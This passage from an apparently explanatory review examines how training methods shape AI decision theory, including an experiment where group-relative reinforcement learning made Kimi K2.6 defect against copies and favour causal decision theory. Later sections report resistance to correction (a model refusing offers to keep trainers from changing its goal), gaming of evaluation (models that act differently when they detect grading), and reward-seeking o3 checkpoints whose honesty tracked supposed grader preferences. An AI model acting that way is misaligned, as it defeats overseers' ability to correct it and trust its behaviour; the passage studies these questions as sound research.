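Ortega and colleagues fix the problem by treating the model's own actions as interventions. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(a) means setting the action to a from outside, which cuts the link between the action and its usual causes. The prize's location then keeps its original probability of ½, and the model predicts finding the prize with the same probability.

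The mistake can build up. In another of their examples, the best of five arms pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. A noisy expert, who knows the best arm, pulls it 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. If a model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull alone multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss should divide those odds by 3, so a pull that loses still doubles them, and the model becomes more confident in the arm. In three sample runs of twenty pulls, this model settled on a wrong arm twice. The model that treated its pulls as interventions found the best arm all three times.

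Ortega and colleagues argue that return conditioning makes the same mistake, because the user chooses the target but the model treats it as information. In the gamble example, a request for 100 has the same effect on the model as a reliable tip that the gamble will pay.

Ortega and colleagues also propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model chooses an action, the expert then reveals what they would have done, and the trainer scores how well the model predicted the expert's action. This requires an available expert during training. Ortega and colleagues leave open how to do the same from fixed recordings.

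### Does the repair require causal reasoning?

*Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*, an online post, says that an agent that takes the action with the highest predicted reward would follow evidential decision theory, and that counterfactual teaching could help produce one that follows causal decision theory.

Oesterheld replied that the prize-or-frog problem doesn't separate the theories. In his view, the difficulty comes from a shift between training and use. The model learned from experts whose choices matched the prize's location, but now makes choices unrelated to it. An evidential reasoner who knows this can keep the probability of each location, and of each result given the choice and location, but treat the choice as independent of the location. This gives ½, the same answer as the intervention.

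He compares the mistake to learning that sick people visit the doctor and then staying home to get evidence of being healthy. Defenders of EDT often answer such cases with the "tickle defence", arguing that someone who already knows their symptoms learns nothing more about their health from deciding whether to go.

Results from Douglas and colleagues fit this view. They trained a model on experts opening a padlock whose code included five random switches that only the experts knew. The model wrongly predicted that its own guesses would work. Retraining the model on its own games, with failed attempts labelled as failures, reduced their measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. Data from the situation in which they would use the model was enough, and the trainers didn't need to give it a causal diagram.

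The theories do give different answers when the link between an act and a hidden fact still holds once the model is used to choose. If a model learned the twin prisoner's dilemma from recordings of exact copies and will also face an exact copy in use, there is no shift between training and use to correct. Treating every output as an intervention would therefore build in CDT's answer.

Meulemans and colleagues deliberately keep this link in their self-predicting agents, but they assume each agent has an accurate hypothesis about itself. The prize-or-frog model lacks one because all its data come from experts.

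Oesterheld also points out a problem with choosing the action with the highest predicted reward. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and its model wrongly predicts that taking the $10 will yield nothing. The agent takes the $5 and never discovers the error. The standard remedy is to collect data while choosing at random among all the actions, but Bell and colleagues showed that in Newcomb-like problems this tends to lead back to CDT's choices.

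### When recorded probabilities are causal

Schulte and Poupart (2025), in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, give a general test for whether the conditional probabilities in recorded data give the causal effects of actions. This holds if the learner observes everything that the policy that produced the data used, and so could have carried out that policy itself. Otherwise, a hidden common cause may mislead the learner.

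Their earlier paper, *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024), illustrates this with an athlete who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A close shot scores only when the athlete is healthy and the goalkeeper is unfit, each of which happens half the time. A coach who can't see the athlete's health finds that half of all recorded close shots score. But if the coach orders a close shot, the athlete may be unhealthy, so the chance of scoring is only a quarter. The athlete can safely use the recorded frequency because they know their own health.

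A learner's own experience normally passes the test, even if it comes from several earlier policies. But in a policy-dependent environment, the policy is a common cause of the act and the reward. Data pooled across policies can therefore make one-boxing look better even though two-boxing earns more under each policy. To recover the causal effect, the learner would also have to record which policy produced each act.

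### Copying a learning algorithm

The recordings can also show an agent that is still learning. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved each complete history, from early failures to later success. They trained a transformer to predict each action from a long stretch of preceding history. Because the source algorithm improves over time, the transformer has to predict the improvement as well.

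The transformer could then learn new tasks by trial and error with its weights fixed, and needed less experience than the algorithm it had copied. A model trained only on expert play did poorly in a bandit test. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a model trained on an optimal policy's actions with random errors added, rather than on real learning histories, failed to generalise to unfamiliar environments.

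Distillation mostly avoids the prize-or-frog problem because the source algorithm bases its actions only on its own history, which the transformer also receives. The problem could return if the recordings leave out early observations that still influence the source's actions.

The distilled model should inherit whatever behaviour the source shows, even where a different policy would earn more. Two of the source algorithms that Laskin and colleagues used would behave differently in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads the current policy:

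- An actor-critic is a policy-gradient method, so if the predictor draws its own sample, its histories would show one-boxing becoming rarer.
- UCB picks the option with the highest average reward plus a bonus for options it has rarely tried. It doesn't randomise, so the predictor foresees its act. One-boxing then returns 10 and two-boxing 5, and its histories would show it settling on one box.

A transformer trained on either set of histories would learn to reproduce that trend. The optimizer would be the same in both cases, so the difference would come entirely from the source. None of Laskin and colleagues' tasks was policy-dependent, so this remains a prediction.

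A distilled model's behavior is harder to foresee if its training included no predictors. According to *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026), such a model infers the task from its history, then acts as the source would on that task. It might mistake Newcomb's problem for an ordinary bandit. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that if rewards never changed in the training histories, a model may learn to keep relying on actions that earned high rewards earlier. It could then be slow to detect that a predictor had begun to respond to it.

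Developers can also let the model depart from the algorithm it imitates. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) notes that distilled models copy the source algorithm's inefficiencies, such as deliberately gradual updates. It therefore also trains the transformer to predict the environment and uses those predictions to plan. In an environment where a predictor responds to the agent's policy, the choice would then depend partly on whether the planner holds that response fixed when it compares actions.

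## Language models trained against copies of themselves

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then usually use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. If an answer's score depends on what a copy of the model answers, the environment is policy-dependent. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each answer with others from the same model. Training this way in a twin prisoner's dilemma teaches the model to defect, and in one experiment it also changed the model's stated views on decision theory.

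### Scoring an answer against its group

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method. For each prompt, the trainer samples several answers from the model, scores each one and subtracts the group's average from each score. The update then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Some versions also divide by the spread of the group's scores, but this step is not used in the experiments described here.

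*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* applied this method by having the model give 16 answers to a prompt and scoring each answer by its average payoff against the other 15. As before, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2.

| Cooperators in the group | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
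|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In every mixed group, a defector outscores a cooperator by an average of 17/15 points per game, or about 1.13. Cooperating lowers an answer's score by 1 point in each of its 15 games, which accounts for 1 point of the average gap. The other 2/15 arises because no answer plays against itself. If k answers cooperate, a defector plays k cooperators but a cooperator plays only k − 1, and each cooperating opponent adds 2 points in one of the 15 games.

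The group's average score is k/16, so the group does better with more cooperators, but the update doesn't reward a higher group average. When all 16 answers cooperate, or all 16 defect, every answer scores the average and the group has no effect on the weights. Only mixed groups change the model, and they always make defection more likely.

Reinforcing raw scores would not solve the problem. A group of 16 cooperators would then strengthen cooperation, but the average update would still favour defecting, as it does with any baseline. Pairing the answers off for single games would not solve it either. Two cooperators and two defectors can be paired in three ways. In one, the cooperators play each other and outscore the defectors by 1. In the other two, each cooperator plays a defector, and the defectors outscore the cooperators by 3.

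The average score therefore falls as training goes on. One commenter thought this meant the algorithm had failed catastrophically. The experimenters replied that standard methods improve a policy against fixed opponents, and that the final policy would do better than the original against the same opponent.

### Training Kimi K2.6 to defect

The August 2026 experiment used Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The experimenters trained a small set of added weights on 32 prompts for 70 steps, by which time training had converged. Each step used 16 answers per prompt, or 512 in total.

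Every prompt told the model that the other player was a copy of it with the same weights and the same prompt. None used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "defect", but Kimi still reliably recognised the prisoner's dilemma. In one prompt, two market vendors could each keep the standard price or slash it. In another, the model had to write a haiku, and the payoffs depended on whether the poem mentioned a river.

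Half of the prompts gave a lone defector 10 points instead of 2. On those prompts, the gap between defectors and cooperators is (8k + 17)/15 points, where k is the number of answers that cooperate. It rises from 1.7 points with one cooperator to 9.1 with fifteen.

The experimenters published samples of Kimi's reasoning about the market stalls. At steps 1 and 35, Kimi argued that two copies would make the same choice, so outcomes in which they differed could not happen, and it held its price. At step 70, it noted that the other vendor was the same model but reasoned that its own choice could not influence one made at the same time, and it slashed its price. These are single samples, so they don't show how common each argument was.

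It is no surprise that Kimi learned to defect, given the general argument about policy gradients and Bell and colleagues' proofs about value learners. The experimenters were more interested in whether training would change Kimi's answers to abstract questions. They asked it 1,000 times which decision theory it thought was correct, and after training it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT. Its other answers mostly favoured functional decision theory (FDT) or updateless decision theory rather than EDT.

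The experimenters also asked Kimi, "Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma?" It answered yes in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But its answer after training depended on the wording. When asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi never answered yes, before or after training. Its reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational.

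The experimenters say the result shows that the effect is possible, using a simplified environment they designed to make it easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that developers will train commercial models on such direct copies of the twin dilemma. More general multi-agent training may involve far more data but push towards CDT more weakly and less consistently, and later training might easily override the effect. They have no good estimate of the effect's size in commercial training. The main results come from one final run on one model, although an earlier run with changing prompts gave broadly similar results.

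### A benchmark that separates attitude from skill

A model might name CDT more often because it has come to prefer the theory, or because training has damaged its ability to reason about the alternatives. DTBench, which Oesterheld and colleagues first described in 2024, helps distinguish these explanations. According to the research group Epoch AI, it contains 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld.

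Of these questions, 407 test skill and have correct answers. One might describe a predictor and ask what CDT recommends. Random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 measure attitudes, for example by asking whether the model itself would recommend one-boxing. These have no correct answers, so the benchmark records whether a response agrees with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Some of the attitude questions never mention a decision theory.

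After training, 24 of Kimi's attitude answers had moved from matching only EDT to matching only CDT, and 2 had moved the other way. Of the 24, only 3 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 concerned stag hunts (games in which cooperating pays only if the other player cooperates too) and 3 were abstract. So the change spread well beyond the kind of game in the training prompts. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the skill questions correctly, and the experimenters found any loss of skill hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

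The strongest models answer almost all the skill questions correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. Its index of reasoning ability leaves out the attitude questions.

More capable models also tend to favour non-causal theories. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* recounts that the original 2024 study found more skilled models were more likely to one-box. Anthropic found a similar trend in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. In the Kimi experiment's comparison, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory in all 100 attempts.

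This trend is the opposite of the effect of training on Kimi. One of the benchmark's developers takes it as evidence that AI companies are not yet doing much of the relevant multi-agent training. Another commenter suspects that models tell users what they think the users want to hear, since people who ask about a theory as obscure as FDT usually like it. Neither explanation has direct evidence.

The attitude score has no separate category for updateless choice. Cooper reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Excluding some confounded questions, 17 remained. EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of those, so a preference for FDT over EDT can explain at most four of the 17.

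Another 16 of the non-EDT answers came from the confounded questions. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives an example in which an AI assistant notices that a programmer's learning algorithm will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which the benchmark counts as the CDT answer, but a supporter of EDT could easily think that a warning is unnecessary.

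### Whether other theories would also defect

One commenter on the Kimi experiment, who generally prefers FDT, argued that FDT and similar theories should probably recommend defecting in this set-up too. If so, the model could learn to defect without moving from a non-causal theory to CDT.

The objection is plausible if the model wants its answer to score above the group's average, which is what training reinforces. If all the copies act alike, they all score the average, whether they cooperate or defect. If they differ, the defectors score above it. Even an agent that thinks it is choosing for every copy would then gain nothing by cooperating. But if the model wants the points described in the prompt, it gets 1 when all the copies cooperate and 0 when they all defect.

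Whether an EDT agent that wants the points cooperates depends, as in Newcomb's problem, on how much it knows about its own policy. If it knows its exact probability of cooperating, it defects. For the prompts that pay a lone defector 2 points, the experimenters derive a more general rule, under which EDT recommends cooperating if the agent's uncertainty about its own cooperation rate accounts for more than half of the variance in its choice.

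For example, an agent might consider every value of its own cooperation rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. If it cooperates, it should expect its copy to cooperate with probability 2/3, and if it defects, with probability 1/3. Cooperating is worth 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 and defecting is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so this agent defects. An agent that thinks its rate is either 0 or 1, but doesn't know which, cooperates.

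The prompts that pay a lone defector 10 give the objection more force. If both copies cooperate with probability p, each expects

p² + 9p(1 − p) = 9p − 8p².

This is highest at p = 9/16, where it is about 2.5, compared with 1 if both always cooperate. An updateless agent that reasons evidentially would therefore defect in 7 of every 16 games, hoping to differ from its copy. If Kimi initially cooperated more than 9/16 of the time on such a prompt, early training moved it towards this policy. But the update doesn't stop there, because it favours defecting at every cooperation rate.

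So the training rewarded defecting and any reasoning that led to it, not CDT specifically. The same commenter accepts that this could still make Kimi more sympathetic to CDT, because CDT's argument for defecting is more straightforward and people generally associate the theory with defection.

### Telling models how similar they are

Without this training, many models still cooperate when they learn that the other player is similar enough. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a similarity score between 0% and 100%, had them play a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and sampled each decision ten times.

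Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. Kimi K2.6, the model in the training experiment, was one of the six and switched sharply. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but less often at higher scores and never at 100%.

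The models rarely appealed to the common good. A language model that classified their reasoning found that they mostly pursued their own payoff, and that arguments from shared reasoning became more common as the score rose, reaching 96% in some cases. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice and used it to calculate expected payoffs, as EDT would. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as CDT would.

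Kundu and colleagues also propose a formal version of this reasoning. A player who considers changing its strategy assumes the other player will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. At b = 0, this gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. At b = 1, the players must choose the strategy that is best when both follow it.

With the payoffs in the 17/15 calculation, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1 directly and loses 2b on average through the other player, so cooperation is stable when b is at least ½. Assortment in an evolving population has the same threshold, although b describes what a player expects rather than who actually meets whom.

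The models' expectations were not always well founded. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated less when the score was described as a measure of difference instead of similarity. A model may therefore use evidential reasoning without checking whether its choice is evidence about the other player's choice.

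Group-relative training works against this kind of cooperation even when the players really are similar. Kimi's training prompts always described an exact copy, but the update rewarded answers that did not account for this.

### Training needs to see both choices

Group-relative training can only change the balance between choices that it samples. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this limit with small language models trained from scratch on text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but if the lock has changed, only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is usually the better choice.

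The researchers controlled how often the models saw anyone switch to the hammer in time, then trained them with a version of GRPO that rewarded solving the puzzle. When the original data contained the switch in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. At 1 in 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and training made switching rarer because it kept reinforcing use of the key.

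Whether a run learned to switch depended on the number of groups in which at least one answer switched and won. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning was about 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and about 90% with 80. A second winner in the same group added little, so dividing the same number of attempts into larger groups made learning less likely. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, where none had before.

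These were single-player puzzles, and the largest model had 85 million parameters, so the figure of 35 may not carry over to Kimi, but the need for mixed groups does. If a model cooperates 90% of the time, about 81% of its groups of 16 contain both choices. If it cooperates 99.9% of the time, only about 1.6% do. The Kimi experiment used 32 × 70 = 2,240 groups, so a model that cooperated 99.9% of the time throughout would still produce about 36 mixed groups. So rare defection slows the drift towards CDT's choice but doesn't rule it out.

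The puzzle experiment may also help explain why Kimi's views spread beyond the training prompts. Most runs that learned to switch did so on all nine rules tested. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that training reinforced a general skill of switching after failure. Training may similarly have reinforced a general style of causal reasoning in Kimi, though neither experiment tests this directly.

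### Scoring that would favour cooperation

The team reward, which gives each player the total payoff of both, should reverse the push towards defection in group-relative training too. In the twin dilemma with a temptation of 2, two cooperators get a total of 2, a cooperator and a defector get 1, and two defectors get 0. If each answer's score is the average total across its 15 games, a cooperator outscores a defector by 14/15 in every mixed group. The difference is 1/15 less than 1 because, again, no answer plays itself.

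If the trainer gives all 16 answers the whole group's total, every answer's reward equals the average and the model doesn't change. To share the reward this widely, the trainer would have to sample several groups for the same prompt and reinforce all the answers in the groups with higher totals.

With a temptation of 10, the reward for a pair's total favours cooperating only when few enough of the group cooperate. If k members cooperate, a cooperator outscores a defector by (142 − 16k)/15, which is positive when k is eight or less and negative when k is nine or more. Training would therefore push the model towards cooperating at close to the best rate of 9/16.

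Giving both copies the same random seed would also favour cooperation, as it does with an ordinary policy gradient. This would work however strong the temptation to defect, because one copy could never defect while the other cooperated. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises this possibility but acknowledges that developers do not usually train models this way.

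Commenters on the Kimi experiment discussed adding random noise to the weights, so that different answers come from slightly different models. As with evolution strategies, this can help only if the model that gives an answer plays against a copy with the same noise.

Shared noise may still fail if the trainer reinforces the sampled answers. Suppose half of the noisy versions cooperate 60% of the time and the other half 40%, and each plays its own copy with a temptation of 2. Cooperating answers then earn 0.04 on average and defecting ones 0.96, because an answer is only weak evidence of which version gave it. If the rates are 90% and 10%, cooperating answers earn 0.64 and defecting ones 0.36. Cooperating answers earn more only if the differences between versions account for more than half of the variance in the answers, which is the experimenters' rule for EDT again. An evolution strategy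 avoids the problem by reinforcing the noise itself, so even small differences in cooperativeness matter.

The experimenters also suggest leaving the scoring unchanged and first teaching the model to follow whichever policy it would want every copy with the same prompt to follow. They argue that the model would then always cooperate, leaving no defecting answers to reinforce. This works for the prompts with a temptation of 2, but with a temptation of 10 the best such policy is to cooperate only 9/16 of the time, so many groups would still contain both cooperating and defecting answers. They recognise this problem for a temptation of 4, where the best rate is 75%, and suggest giving the model an external source of random numbers.

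None of the people who proposed these changes report testing them on a language model. A new scoring rule would probably work better early in training, because once a model defects 99.9% of the time, only 1.6% of groups would contain a cooperating answer.

It is also unclear whether such training would change a model's views on decision theory or only its choices. One commenter expects rewards for cooperation to make models favour EDT, FDT or updateless choice, by the same mechanism that made Kimi favour CDT. Another points out that a model could learn to do what it predicts its developer would want, and so cooperate with its copies without changing its views.

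## Which level predicts behaviour after deployment

A model that defects against its copies may have learned a habit of defecting, or it may work out each time that defecting gives it a higher payoff. As long as the game stays the same, its choices look identical either way. A researcher can tell the two apart by freezing the weights, changing the payoffs or the predictor, and seeing whether the behaviour changes at once or only after retraining.

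### Freezing the weights

Suppose training produces a policy that takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The trainer then stops updating the weights, uses a coin toss instead of a predictor to decide whether to fill the closed box, and tells the policy about the change. Taking both boxes is now better by the amount in the transparent box. A policy that switches immediately can adapt without the optimizer, whereas one that keeps taking one box until training resumes relies on the optimizer to adapt.

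The policy needs enough information to learn what has changed. If nobody mentions the coin, the policy may one-box only because it has no information about the coin. A researcher can describe the new rules in the prompt or give the policy enough rounds to learn them from the results.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar test to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In the paper's main example, a mouse on ice goes left or right to look for cheese. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead, going right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that learns about the change will start going left.

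By this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, but the learned policy in general is not, because its behaviour stays the same when the effects of its actions change.

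Exceptions include networks that learn within an episode and language models that respond to a description of their situation. Most language models Kundu and colleagues tested switched between defecting and cooperating according to the similarity score in the prompt. But some responded even to meaningless scores, so a model that adapts to a description of its situation won't necessarily adapt to the actual situation.

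### Newcomb's problem as a diagram

MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem as a mechanised causal graph, which shows both the events in a single round and the rules that produce them. The diagram has two layers:

- The lower layer contains the decision, the prediction and the payoff. Arrows run from the decision and the prediction to the payoff, but no arrow connects the decision with the prediction.
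- The upper layer contains the agent's decision rule and the predictor's rule, each with an arrow down to the event it produces. Another arrow runs from the agent's rule to the predictor's, because the predictor responds to the kind of agent it faces.

Each decision theory uses this diagram differently. CDT sets the decision from outside, which cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the decision, so the decision carries no information about the prediction. EDT treats the decision as an observation that gives evidence about the agent's rule, and through it about the predictor's rule, the prediction and the payoff. Updateless choice sets the decision rule itself, which affects the payoff through both the decision and the prediction.

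MacDermott and colleagues also describe how an outsider could collect the data for these calculations. For CDT, the outsider would randomly assign acts to similar agents facing the same problem, in a way the predictor can't foresee. For an updateless version of CDT, the outsider would randomly assign whole decision rules. Training already involves similar experiments. A policy gradient with independent samples varies the act while keeping the rule fixed, and an evolution strategy varies the rule.

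We can show the freeze test in this diagram by extending the upper layer to include the rule that sets the payoffs. During training, an arrow runs from this rule to the agent's decision rule, because different payoffs would have led the optimizer to a different policy. Freezing the weights removes that arrow. Kenton and colleagues similarly distinguish changes that happen before an agent settles on a policy, which it can adapt to, from later changes, which it can't.

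The answer partly depends on what the diagram includes. Suppose a frozen language model reads the payoffs in its prompt and chooses accordingly. If the diagram includes the prompt as an event, the model's decision rule never changes, because it already specifies what to do for each prompt. Otherwise, the model seems to adopt a new rule when the payoffs in the prompt change.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their classifications depend on the choice of variables. In their actor-critic example, a critic estimates the reward from each action and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. If the critic's estimates stay fixed, the actor doesn't respond to changes in the environment. But a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic shows a single agent that does respond. A researcher therefore has to specify which parts stay fixed before asking where the adaptation happens.

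Kenton and colleagues' procedure can also misclassify decisions in policy-dependent environments. In one of their examples, the first of two players can directly affect only the second player's payoff, while the second player's choice affects both payoffs. The first player's decision rule may still affect its own payoff, because the second player adapts to that rule. The procedure assumes that players don't exploit this influence, so it wrongly classifies the first player's decision as a chance event. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use such influence. Whole-policy selection can produce agents that do, because it scores each rule together with the responses to it.

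### Frozen weights on familiar tasks

If the weights are frozen and the policy faces the same situations as in training, its training record is enough to predict its behaviour. Suppose it took one box in all of its last 10,000 episodes, with its weights barely changing. We can then be about 95% confident that it takes both boxes in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 episodes. This prediction holds whether the policy takes one box out of habit or reasons about predictors each time.

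Someone without the training record can often predict a policy's behaviour from the training method. For example, an ordinary policy gradient against independently sampled copies should produce a policy that defects, if training ran long enough.

These predictions are about behaviour, and returns may still change. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a careful self-driving car keeps its driving style after deployment, but its journeys get longer once other drivers adapt to it.

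A task may also be less familiar to the policy than it looks to the trainer. A language model that can detect whether it is being graded may respond differently to the same request in training and in deployment. Its training record then predicts its behaviour only where it treats the conditions of training as still applying.

### Frozen weights on new tasks

On a new task, the training record may fit several policies that would now behave differently, so the prediction depends on what the policy does internally. Suppose whole-policy selection has trained a policy to take one box when the transparent box holds 5 and the closed box holds 10 or nothing. It may do this out of habit, because it works out a commitment at the start of each episode and then follows it, or because it reasons about policies at the moment of choice. With the weights frozen, these should produce the following choices:

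| What changes | Habit | Commitment made at the start | Reasoning at the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin replaces the predictor, announced at the start | one box | both boxes | both boxes |
| A coin replaces the predictor, announced just before the choice | one box | one box | both boxes |
| The transparent box holds 8 | one box | one box | one box |
| The transparent box holds 12, announced at the start | one box | both boxes | both boxes |
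| The transparent box holds 12, announced just before the choice | one box | one box | both boxes |

Changing the stakes is a useful test only if it changes which policy is best. If the visible amount rises to 8, always taking one box is still best, because it earns 10 and always taking both earns only 8. At 12, always taking both boxes earns more, even though the predictor leaves the closed box empty.

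The table can't show which kind of reasoning is involved, because an evidential reasoner that is unsure of its own policy would make the same choices as an updateless reasoner, which reasons about policies. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes would distinguish them, because an evidential reasoner that sees both boxes full takes both, while an updateless reasoner takes one.

A policy might also reason causally but take one box because it thinks it could be the predictor's simulation. The researcher could test for this by using a predictor that works from statistics about the weights and never runs the policy. A causal policy that knows how this predictor works no longer has a reason to take one box, but a policy that reasons evidentially or updatelessly still does.

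### Continued training

If the weights keep changing after deployment, the optimizer's rule matters again. Suppose an evolution strategy has produced a policy that takes one box, and a company then fine-tunes it with an ordinary policy gradient while the predictor draws independent samples. In the simplest model, a single weight sets the log-odds of one-boxing, and its average update is proportional to −5 × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one-boxing.

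The update is tiny when p is close to 1, because the policy rarely takes both boxes. With a step size of 0.1, p takes about 220 updates to fall from 99% to 50%, but fewer than 30 more to fall to 10%. Starting from 99.9%, it takes about 2,000 updates to reach 50%. A deployed policy could therefore look stable for a long time and then change quickly. If it never took both boxes, the policy gradient would not change it.

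A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that if selection continues throughout deployment, a forecast has to specify which moment in deployment it is about. A policy might at first show the behaviour its original optimizer reinforced, and later the behaviour reinforced by the optimizer that trains it during deployment.

Some parts of a system may keep learning while others are frozen. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to remove a content recommender's incentive to change users' opinions by training it on the clicks that a model of its users predicts, instead of on actual clicks. But if developers fit the user model to data about how people responded to earlier recommendations, a change in how recommendations affect opinions will change the predicted clicks, and so change the policy trained on them. The incentive can therefore return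 through the user model.

A policy that knows about future updates may also take them into account. Carlsmith examines whether models will develop goals that extend beyond an episode, which he defines as the period over which training is sensitive to an action's consequences. One reason to expect such goals is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model that learns to solve a problem in five minutes may still care about the solution an hour later. On the other hand, training punishes a model whenever it gives up reward within the episode for something later.

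Trainers can strengthen the pressure towards short-term goals by offering a model fewer gold coins now in exchange for more later, and training it to refuse. Carlsmith thinks this works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands, a model that wants as many coins as possible over all time might refuse the offer to keep the trainer from changing its goal. Its refusal would look the same as that of a model with no interest in later coins.

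### Do trained policies pursue reward?

On a new task, the policy's choice depends on its goal as well as its decision theory. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the usual terms for learned goals. A base optimizer, such as gradient descent, searches for a model that scores well. If that model also searches for options that do well by some internal objective, it is a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one used to score it. Similarly, a base optimizer that favours one-boxing may produce a model that compares options by their causal effects but has an objective that makes one-boxing worthwhile.

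Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that policies trained by policy gradients probably won't value reward above everything else. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the computations it strengthens are mostly about rubbish and bins, so the robot will probably come to care about tidying up.

Turner considers the objection that training selects policies for high reward. He replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals whose main aim is fitness.

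Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that reward doesn't perfectly match the intended task in practice, so a policy that understands the world well and chooses whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than one that just tries to complete the task. He considers this a strong initial reason to expect training to find such a policy, even though gradient descent doesn't always find the highest-scoring one.

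A variation on Newcomb's problem shows how a policy that pursues money can differ from one that pursues recorded reward. Suppose one-boxing normally earns a recorded reward of 10 and two-boxing earns 5, but in 5% of episodes a visible fault swaps the two records. The money-seeking policy always takes one box, and its recorded reward averages 9.75. The reward-seeking policy takes both boxes only when it notices the fault, and averages 10. Without the fault, the two policies earn the same, so their scores give no reason to expect one over the other. Even with the fault, training favours the reward-seeking policy only if the policy being trained tries two-boxing when the fault appears.

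Turner replied to Christiano that a capable policy might prevent this. For example, a policy that values raspberries might foresee that eating a blueberry would train it to want blueberries, and so avoid eating one. Another commenter objected that a policy able to predict the update could also predict the larger reward, and would therefore eat the blueberry. This follows only if the policy already chooses by predicted reward.

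There is now some experimental evidence on whether language models pursue reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents implying that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then measured how far each copy's code followed the grader's supposed preference.

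They applied this method to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more, while their responses to other authorities changed much less. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task no matter what.

This favours Christiano's expectation that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what earns reward. It doesn't refute Turner's claim, because Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish models that value the grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect another goal. Turner also hadn't analysed how pretraining a language model before reinforcement learning would affect the argument.

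### What selection implies about decision theory

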